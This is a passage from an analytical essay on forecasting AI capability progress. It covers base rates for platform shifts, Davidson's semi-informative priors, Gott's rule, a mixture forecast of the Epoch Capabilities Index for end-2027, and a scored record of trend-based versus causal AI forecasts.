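| Deep learning, transformer, reasoning training | 70 | 3 | 8% |
| Those three, plus expert systems and statistical learning | 70 | 5 | 13% |
| Bends in the industry's ECI trend | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| Bends in either OpenAI's or Anthropic's ECI trend | 5 | 2 | 49% |

The second row corrects a bias from the choice of start date. Someone who starts the count in 2012 because deep learning took off that year guarantees that the period contains at least one shift. Sevilla and Erdil point out that an event that had to be in the data is not evidence about the rate, so the forecaster should leave it out. For general use, they then add one imaginary event, mainly to make the formula work when nothing has happened yet. Adding it here would bring the answer back to 33%, but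 they warn that this exaggerates the chance of rare events. A forecaster with several real shifts to count can do without it.

The 70-year count, by contrast, gives too low a chance of a shift if it lists only recent ones. AI researchers also took up expert systems around 1980 and statistical learning in the 1990s, and including both raises the chance from 8% to 13%.

The last two rows depend on why OpenAI and Anthropic sped up, which is unsettled. If nostalgebraist is right that they sped up a year apart for the same reason, there was one shift and it spread. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speedup, that speedup was a separate event, though arguably not a new platform.

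Both the start date and the definition are choices of reference class. Starting in 2012 assumes that the next two years will resemble the period of large budgets and deep networks, while starting in 1956 gives equal weight to decades when the field was tiny. The recent period is more similar to the years being forecast, but it contains only two or three events.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI assistance makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. If new platforms also arrived 1.7 times as fast, two years would be equivalent to 3.4 years at the old rate, and the 33% would rise to 48%. However, most of METR's evidence concerns improvements to existing models, and finding a new platform may be a different kind of work.

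### A kind of shift that has never happened

The number of past shifts is weak evidence about a shift of an entirely new kind. Davidson (2021) faced this problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an Open Philanthropy report. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

Laplace's rule is a poor guide here because it gives any new event a 50% chance on the first trial, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains. Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, p, chosen from reference classes. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

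1/(1/p + n)

With p = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's reference classes included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. These led Davidson to a central value of 1/300 for the first year of research, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

The table applies the formula to the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, with each calendar year as a trial.

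| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The choice of start date greatly affects the forecast under Laplace's rule, but it has hardly any effect when the first-trial probability, p, is small. Setting p to 1/300 is like having already seen 299 failures, so 44 more or fewer failures make little difference. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the reference classes used to set p.

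Davidson also tried measuring trials in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing, so the years ahead contain more trials, which raises the probability. The central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's framework, objected that AI research has no clear first trial and called the method useless. No one can observe p, but a forecaster who rejects the method still has to put some number on an unprecedented event, and Davidson's method makes it easy to see which comparison its estimate depends on.

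### The rule that a trend will last as long again

A popular shortcut uses only the age of the trend. If we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, there is an even chance that we are in its first half, and so an even chance that it will last at least as long again. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of this argument in 1993. The chance that something n years old will end within the next m years is m/(m + n), which is the Poisson formula with k = 1.

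The ECI trend for reasoning models began in September 2024, so it is about 27 months old. The rule gives it a 32% chance of ending by the end of 2027, a 47% chance of ending within two years, and an even chance of lasting until early 2029. The transformer is nine and a half years old, so the rule gives it only a 17% chance of being replaced within two years.

A forecaster has to decide exactly what is supposed to end. The assumption that the forecaster is observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people pay most attention to a trend just after it has changed. The rule does not indicate whether the next trend will be faster or slower.

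### The case for a slowdown

The most specific argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning is catching up with pretraining, which can happen only once. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates that if the catch-up ended soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total. On the ECI, a year of progress at the pre-2024 rate is about 8 points.

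Better data may also become harder to find. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, while newer architectures and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these improvements raised efficiency by 88% a year. If data stopped improving and the other improvements continued at the same rate, efficiency would rise by 24% a year. But Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and scored the models on fairly easy tests. A method's advantage can be much larger at the scale of the leading models, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer.

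Computing power looks less likely to run short before 2028. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. An earlier Epoch AI study, summarised in *Epoch impact report 2025*, concluded that developers could probably overcome the obstacles to scaling until 2030. Still, fourfold growth can't go on for long. It would raise Anthropic's spending from an annual rate of $40 billion to $160 billion after one year and more than $2.5 trillion after three.

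Results from 2026 mostly count against an early slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2's record was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving. If gw is right that those figures reflect two years of delayed work, some of that improvement could soon run out. A slowdown by the end of 2027 is plausible, but there is little sign that one has begun.

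### The case for a much faster successor

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) makes the most radical case for a new platform. Byrnes does not expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, however much developers scale or extend them. Byrnes expects researchers to discover a different kind of learning algorithm instead, closer to the one in the human brain.

Byrnes concludes that there is at least one powerful learning algorithm left to find. The main evidence is the brain. Its plan has to fit in a fairly small genome, and the same basic design has let people invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does this.

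Byrnes guesses that the successor would need so little computing power that one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level. Going from a seemingly irrelevant prototype to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario implies millions. If so, the successor would barely appear on any capability index before it passed every other system, and forecasters would get no warning from trend lines.

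Byrnes concedes that the reference class is unfavourable, because technologies with great profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that unlock huge new capabilities and that someone could have made years earlier. Byrnes's exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader objected that several newer architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that these architectures may share a limit because they share an overall approach, so a truly different approach might escape it. Comparing variants of today's networks can't resolve this central disagreement.

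A more favourable commenter estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 by 2030. Many more groups could then afford to experiment at that scale. Even so, the commenter thought this reasoning alone supported at most about a 25% chance of a new route to AGI within ten years. At a constant rate, that is 6% in two years.

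Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. An OpenAI model has since solved another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as gw mentions. The solution is a good example of a long-standing problem being solved, but it is also evidence against Byrnes's low opinion of existing AI. Byrnes had expected language models to help find the next platform only in the way earlier research software did. Systems that can solve a problem like Navier–Stokes could plausibly do more than that.

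No brain-like successor appeared in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, still describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. This absence is only weak evidence against Byrnes, who estimated in June 2025 that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away. Even on Byrnes's view, the successor is very unlikely to arrive within a forecast that ends in 2027.

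A slowdown could also make a successor arrive sooner. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the argument that labs are content to scale while scaling works, but would all start searching for a new platform if it stopped working. One commenter thought that competing companies are already trying every approach, but agreed that they would not put their full effort into the search until scaling stalled. If the argument is right, a ten-year forecast should allow for a slowdown followed by a faster successor. The year to the end of 2027 is probably too short for both to happen in sequence.

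### A mixture forecast for the end of 2027

A mixture forecast gives each possibility its own distribution and weights that distribution by the possibility's probability. A rate of three shifts in 14 years implies a 20% chance of another in the 13 months from early December 2026 to the end of 2027, and a rate of three in 70 years implies a 4% chance.

This forecast gives an ordinary faster platform a 12% chance, the middle of that range. The figure could be lower because some new platforms don't raise the leading scores in their first year, as with neural translation in 2014, or higher because AI assists with research.

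Suppose the new platform doubles the rate of progress, roughly as the 2024 shift did, and adds a jump of 3 points. If it arrives halfway through the period, the faster rate adds 7 or 8 points by the end of 2027. The median for this case is about 198, with a wide range because the shift's timing and strength are uncertain.

In the slowdown scenario, progress falls to between 6 and 8 points a year. The ends of that range are Epoch AI's rate for models without reasoning training and the rate before April 2024. The resulting median is about 180. The scenario's weight is only 15% because the no-shift range already includes a return to the old pace near its lower end.

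The last case is runaway progress, caused by either a successor like the one Byrnes describes or AI that takes over AI research. It gets a 3% probability, and any score above 210 would fit it.

| Case | Weight | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 70% | 188 | 181 to 198 |
| Slowdown | 15% | 180 | 175 to 185 |
| Faster platform | 12% | 198 | 188 to 212 |
| Runaway progress | 3% | Above 210 | Not estimated |

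The three cases other than "no shift" total 30%, close to the 32% chance that Gott's rule gives for the trend ending. This is a rough check rather than independent confirmation, because all the weights are judgements.

To combine the cases, treat the errors on each side of a median as normal, with a separate spread above and below it. The mixture then compares with the original forecast as follows:

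| ECI record at the end of 2027 | No shift | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 179 | 177 |
| 10th percentile | 181 | 179 |
| Median | 188 | 188 |
| 90th percentile | 198 | 202 |
| 95th percentile | 201 | 209 |
| Chance of more than 210 | 0.2% | 5% |

The median stays at 188 because the slowdown and the faster cases have equal weight and shift it in opposite directions. The 80% range widens from 17 points to 23, mostly at the top. The probabilities of extreme scores change most, with the chance of a score above 210 rising from almost zero to one in twenty.

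A forecaster can publish a useful range without settling the dispute over the start date, because it changes the forecast only slightly. If the weight on a faster platform is 4% instead of 12%, with the difference going to "no shift", the median is 187 and the 90th percentile is 200. With a weight of 20%, they are 189 and 204.

The 3% probability of runaway progress matters more. Lifland and colleagues all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring an AI system that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. Anyone who shares that view should give runaway progress a much higher probability, and raising it to 10% would put the 90th percentile above 210. Counting past platform shifts can't settle which probability is right, because the disagreement is about how much AI will speed up AI research.

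The allowance for a new platform also grows quickly with the length of the forecast. On the 14-year count, the chance of a shift rises from 20% over 13 months to 33% over two years, and a shift halfway through has nearly twice as long to affect the result. Weighted by the chance of a shift, the average gain from a doubled rate rises from about 1.5 points to nearly 5.

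## When to rely on a causal model: the dispute and the forecasting record

Forecasters can learn little from earlier platform shifts about how much AI will speed up AI research, because AI did little of the research behind those shifts. They can instead build a causal model of that process or look for the closest historical cases. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this choice on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and forecasters still use their arguments. Enough AI forecasts have come due to compare those arguments with a short track record.

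### Farming and industry as a reference class

Hanson's class consists of the times when the world economy began growing much faster. By Hanson's estimates, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. If the next era brought a speedup in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. The forecast doesn't depend on a theory of the technology behind the new era, although Hanson expects that technology to be software copies of human brains.

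Yudkowsky replied that cases like these are few, resemble advanced AI only loosely, and are easy to cherry-pick. Farmers and factory owners invented with the same kind of brain as foragers. An AI that designs better AI would improve the inventor itself, and he argued that we can predict the effect only by modelling that feedback.

Two cases establish very little. If we treat the logarithms of the two speedups as draws from a normal distribution, an 80% prediction interval for the next speedup runs from about 3-fold to 5,500-fold. The economy would double every five and a half years at the low end and every day at the high end.

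Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn’t magic*, adds that the agricultural and industrial revolutions each have a decent explanation specific to their time and place, so they probably share no cause that would extend to AI. A commenter defending Hanson suggested that both may have changed how innovations spread, as denser populations allowed more division of labour. As a test, Armstrong asked whether finding a trove of documents about the industrial revolution would change our view of the agricultural one. The commenter thought a large enough trove might.

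The same test is useful for AI reference classes, and platform shifts do better on it than growth eras. For example, the finding that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power changes what we should expect from small trials of the next architecture.

Hanson's best reply is that a forecaster can pick a causal mechanism to suit a conclusion as easily as a reference class, and that a mechanism that has never operated has no record to check. He argued in 2008 that we should trust an abstraction about the future only after it has explained plenty of familiar cases. Yudkowsky's objections are also strongest against someone who relies on a single class. A commenter on Manheim (2020), *Multitudinous outside views*, complained that Yudkowsky had attacked only this weak approach, when combining several rough classes would plausibly do much better.

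### What people mean by the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects to the term “outside view.” It originally meant reference class forecasting and owes its good reputation to that method. Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists other things that people had come to call by the same name, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Cotra's model of AI timelines appears on both the paper's list of outside views and its list of inside views.

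The evidence for reference class forecasting doesn't support its looser uses. Suppose someone moves a forecast later because AI enthusiasts tend to expect things too soon. To use reference class forecasting, they would check how far similar forecasts had missed. If they instead guess the size of the correction and ignore biases in the other direction, they are relying on intuition, even if they call it reference class forecasting.

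Kokotajlo recommends dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method used instead. One reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give them up. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask what a speaker means. Another reader found the distinction useful for separating arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, as long as neither label implies that an argument is good. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by the original recommendation.

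Anyone scoring forecasts has to follow Kokotajlo's advice and name the specific method used, even if they just say "outside view" in conversation. Trend lines fitted to recent models and surveys of researchers are both called outside views, but the two methods' errors since 2024 have been very different.

### Why the cases in a class are alike

Manheim argues that nobody can choose a reference class without some model of what makes its members similar. In one example, Tesla shares cost $1,800, though for 90% of the previous year they had cost between $200 and $1,000. The share of days spent at each past price is plainly the wrong basis for a forecast. If prices follow something like a random walk, the forecaster should look at the sizes of past price changes instead, and options prices already reflect the size of the changes traders expect. Manheim recalls that in forecasting tournaments,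 copying the distribution implied by options prices did far better than models that other strong forecasters had built from historical data.

AI forecasters also use a causal model when they extrapolate a time horizon's growth rate rather than its average past level. Manheim's point matters more when people dispute the model, as with Anthropic's speedup, because those who disagree about the cause will also disagree about which reference class to use.

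But a reference class can work even when nobody knows why its members are alike. Farmer and Lafond used a formula to predict the typical size of forecast errors across 53 technologies without explaining why any of them got cheaper. Armstrong makes a similar allowance for Moore's law, which held through several changes in chip technology. A trend that long and regular probably has an explanation, even if people disagree about what it is. Manheim's readers also pointed out that a forecaster advised to use a good model still needs a way to identify one, and one reader offered $100 to anybody who could solve that problem.

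Manheim is wary of detailed models too. People forecasting Covid deaths often began with a simple trend and a suitably wide range. Some then switched to an epidemic simulation, varied the infection rate, and got a much narrower range, because the simulation seemed to cover the obvious sources of uncertainty. Its assumptions failed when schools reopened or treatments improved. The extra detail perhaps improved the central forecast slightly but made the range far worse.

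### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on several benchmarks. For June 2022, their median forecast was 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual records were 50.3% and 67.5%. The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters had not expected it to reach about 50% until 2025. Google reached 50.3% on MATH with Minerva, a large language model that it trained further on scientific text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning many times for each problem, and the most common answer was used.

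This was a failure of expert judgement more than of any particular method. MATH was only a few months old, so it had no trend to extrapolate, and the forecasters submitted probabilities rather than a standard procedure for producing them. They also overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering.

The September 2024 backtest by Ho and colleagues is a cleaner test of extrapolation, because every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model. The trend line came out only slightly too low, but a small error on the index can be a large one in hours. By their conversion formula, a shortfall of 0.1 units means the actual time horizon was 45% longer than forecast. They also ran the test a year later, so no one had to commit to the forecast in advance.

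*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores forecasts that people committed to. In August 2025, Todd joined a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both of Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

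Todd blames two mistakes. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new. Todd also measured progress in percentage points, which is misleading on a test where scores follow a logistic curve. Going from 2% to 4% on such a test roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does going from 10% to 20%, but going from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter. Todd fixed both mistakes at the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved. Todd's forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 still looked about right in October. Most of the panel had expected three hours, which a model reached in April.

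Expert surveys did much worse. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI reached this milestone less than two years later. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%, partly because of doubts that skill at problems with known answers would carry over to new ones.

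Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one benchmark on which forecasters slightly overestimated progress, though chance may explain the difference. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low much more consistently than forecasts of economic effects.

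### A jump that did not come

Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by August 2025, based on a causal argument. At the start of that year, developers were about to put far more computing power into reinforcement learning and were also learning to make very large training runs work.

Both of the expected causes materialised. Developers scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal, and several completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. But no large jump followed, and GPT-5's horizon in August was two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt had been right about what developers would do and wrong about how much it would help. (Eight hours was a plausible fast outcome and not Greenblatt's median, so missing it is less embarrassing than missing a firm prediction.)

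A plain trend would have been closer. Starting from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, a seven-month doubling time gives 88 minutes for August 2025. That is 0.6 doublings too low, while the eight-hour case was 1.8 doublings too high. A forecaster who averaged the logarithms of the two estimates, giving the causal case about a quarter of the weight, would have been almost exactly right.

Greenblatt then cut the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. That rate was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, it implies 4.8 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but the measured figure was 12 hours. Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above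 expectations, and that Opus 4.6 was again above expectations.

The expected jump did not happen, which was good evidence that reinforcement learning would not deliver all its gains at once, but weaker evidence about the rate of progress over the following year. Greenblatt had measured a doubling time of 135 days for 2025 up to that point, and had expected progress to slow.

### Grading a causal scenario

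*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research, and it includes enough numbers to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. They raised the figure to 75% in July after more data came in, and Todd cites an August estimate of 70 to 90%.

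The two graders also wrote the scenario, and the grade depends on how they combine its predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% on the original data. Naam would give a far lower grade, because the scenario's task lengths are about 100 times those in OpenAI's internal work. However, the scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

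This is a respectable record for a scenario that many people considered extreme. It overestimated the pace of progress on most measures, but by less than the expert survey underestimated progress in mathematics.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

The group behind *AI 2027* later built the AI Futures Model, which simulates how better AI coders and researchers speed up further progress. This causal model still needs trends as inputs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

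In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) added another input, the speedup that engineers get from AI, but their forecast dates hardly changed. They extrapolated the speedup minus one, since a speedup of one means that AI is no help. They considered this better than using time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace an engineer.

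METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later, and Lifland and colleagues inferred from it a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

They then conditioned the model on the new estimate:

1. Keep the model and its ranges of parameter values as they were in August.
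2. Simulate many possible histories, each with its own parameter values.
3. Discard every history in which AI's contribution in November 2026 does not match 1.7.
4. Read the forecast from the histories that remain.

In the surviving histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff, is February 2027. The date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the histories that passed the first filter. A simpler extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027, and their other simple methods give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Based on these results, they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar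 work before 2028.

Filtering is the correct way to update a model that is basically right. But it can only choose among histories the model is able to produce, and a result that the model considered so unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in it in August, and thought that if it was wrong, a speedup of at least 1.7 had a 30% chance. The odds after seeing such a speedup are

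(0.9 × 0.04) : (0.1 × 0.30) = 0.036 : 0.030

so confidence in the model falls to 55%. The February 2027 median should then get only about half the weight.

The filter also uses 1.7 as if it were known, but METR's range for the total speedup was 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the logarithm of the total speedup, a total of 2 implies an AI speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. A total of 1.3 implies only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

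Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the model's parameter values and its structure. One of their leading candidates concerns AI coders that are almost able to replace engineers. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. This leaves the forecast uncertain, since correcting the parameters and adding a missing mechanism could imply quite different dates.

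Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the 1.7 figure. In one calculation, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast for overall progress to be about 1.6 times as fast. A company with that much help would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that researchers work only 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

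Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger, because the comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out whatever that model already contributed and OpenAI is not Anthropic. The objection is still strong, because it tests the causal model against choices that researchers can imagine making. Tadepalli also argues that METR's evidence bears only on the automation of AI research. It doesn't show whether a shortage of data will slow the next step, from AI that excels at research to AI that excels at everything.

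In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspects that many people who changed their forecasts in November were catching up with evidence they had ignored for months.

### What the record can rank

| Forecast | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Forecasters' judgement | Odds of a correct answer on MATH 7 times too low |
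| Ho and colleagues, from September 2024 | Trend line, backtested | Slightly too low |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Causal argument for a fast outcome | Time horizon 3.5 times too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Causal scenario | Pace too fast, at first by about half |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Trend with a 170-day doubling time | Time horizon 2.5 times too low after six months |
| Todd, August 2025 | Partly a blend of old and new trends | Odds on FrontierMath 33 times too low, three months early |
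| Cotra, January 2026 | Long-run trend, adjusted upwards | Median of 24 hours passed by November |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Causal model with trend inputs | Inferred speedup had less than a 4% chance |

The five forecasts from trends or judgement were all too low, while two of the three causal forecasts were too high. This is weak evidence that trends generally give low forecasts and causal models high ones, because seven of the eight forecasts cover the same two years and most of the errors have a common source. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so any forecast that assumed a return to the old rate was too low.

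Much of the error in the trend forecasts came from the choice of reference class rather than from the use of one. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, a 170-day doubling time gives 15 hours for November 2026. Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time for 2025 gives 24 hours, and a 3.5-month doubling time gives 45 hours, close to the working week that models actually reached. A forecaster could have done well with a trend alone, but only by relying on a very short stretch of the data.

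Few of the comparisons are direct, either. For the time horizon in August 2025, a causal forecast and a trend forecast were made at about the same date, and the trend forecast was more accurate. Nobody published a matching trend forecast for the speedup that the AI Futures Model did not predict. Even if one method were closer three quarters of the time, we would need about 29 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If it were closer 60% of the time, we would need about 190.

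Selection further weakens the record. People publish reviews of forecasts that missed in an interesting way, and several forecasters in the record graded themselves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration and lacks independent tests of its influential models. The cases are good evidence about particular mistakes, such as averaging an old rate with a new one for too long, but they can't show which of the two approaches is better.

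### When each approach deserves more weight

An additional close case helps most when there are few. If speedups vary as much as those from farming and industry did, an 80% prediction interval from two cases extends 45-fold above and below the central estimate. With five cases it would extend about 5-fold, and with ten about 4-fold. A forecaster with five or more close cases should therefore start from the reference class and use a causal model only to adjust the result. With one or two, the class shows little more than that large changes happen, and even a rough causal model may be more informative. Armstrong's test helps decide whether a case is close enough to count. AI's four successful platform shifts fall just short of five, and their effects are hard to measure on one scale.

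A causal model deserves more weight when researchers have measured the size of each effect and not only its direction. For example, Gundlach and colleagues' measurements of the transformer are a reasonable basis for predicting the effect of the next increase in scale. Greenblatt had good evidence that more reinforcement learning would help, but little on how much. Evidence of direction alone should extend the forecast's range on one side and move the median only slightly. Estimates of how much AI now speeds up AI research run from a factor of about 1.1 to 1.7, and hardly any evidence shows how quickly further improvements become harder to find. A model should also gain weight if it predicts something a trend line would have missed. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be a clear test of this for the AI Futures Model.

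Over the next six months or so, forecasters should give the most weight to the latest score and the recent rate, because even a powerful new mechanism has little time to take effect. Between about one and three years, a feedback loop or a chip shortage can change the rate itself, so causal evidence should count for more, especially in estimating the extremes of the forecast. Beyond three years, both approaches become less reliable. Trends run into limits, such as spending that cannot keep quadrupling, and models of compounding progress become very sensitive to their assumptions. Mowshowitz notes that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when things happen. At this range, a broad class of technologies is more useful for setting the width of the forecast range, and a causal model is more useful for identifying what could stop the trend.

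The ECI forecast for the end of 2027 has a horizon of about 13 months, near the short end of the middle range. The recent rate should therefore set its median, while the causal evidence about AI research mainly determines how much probability to put on scores above 210.
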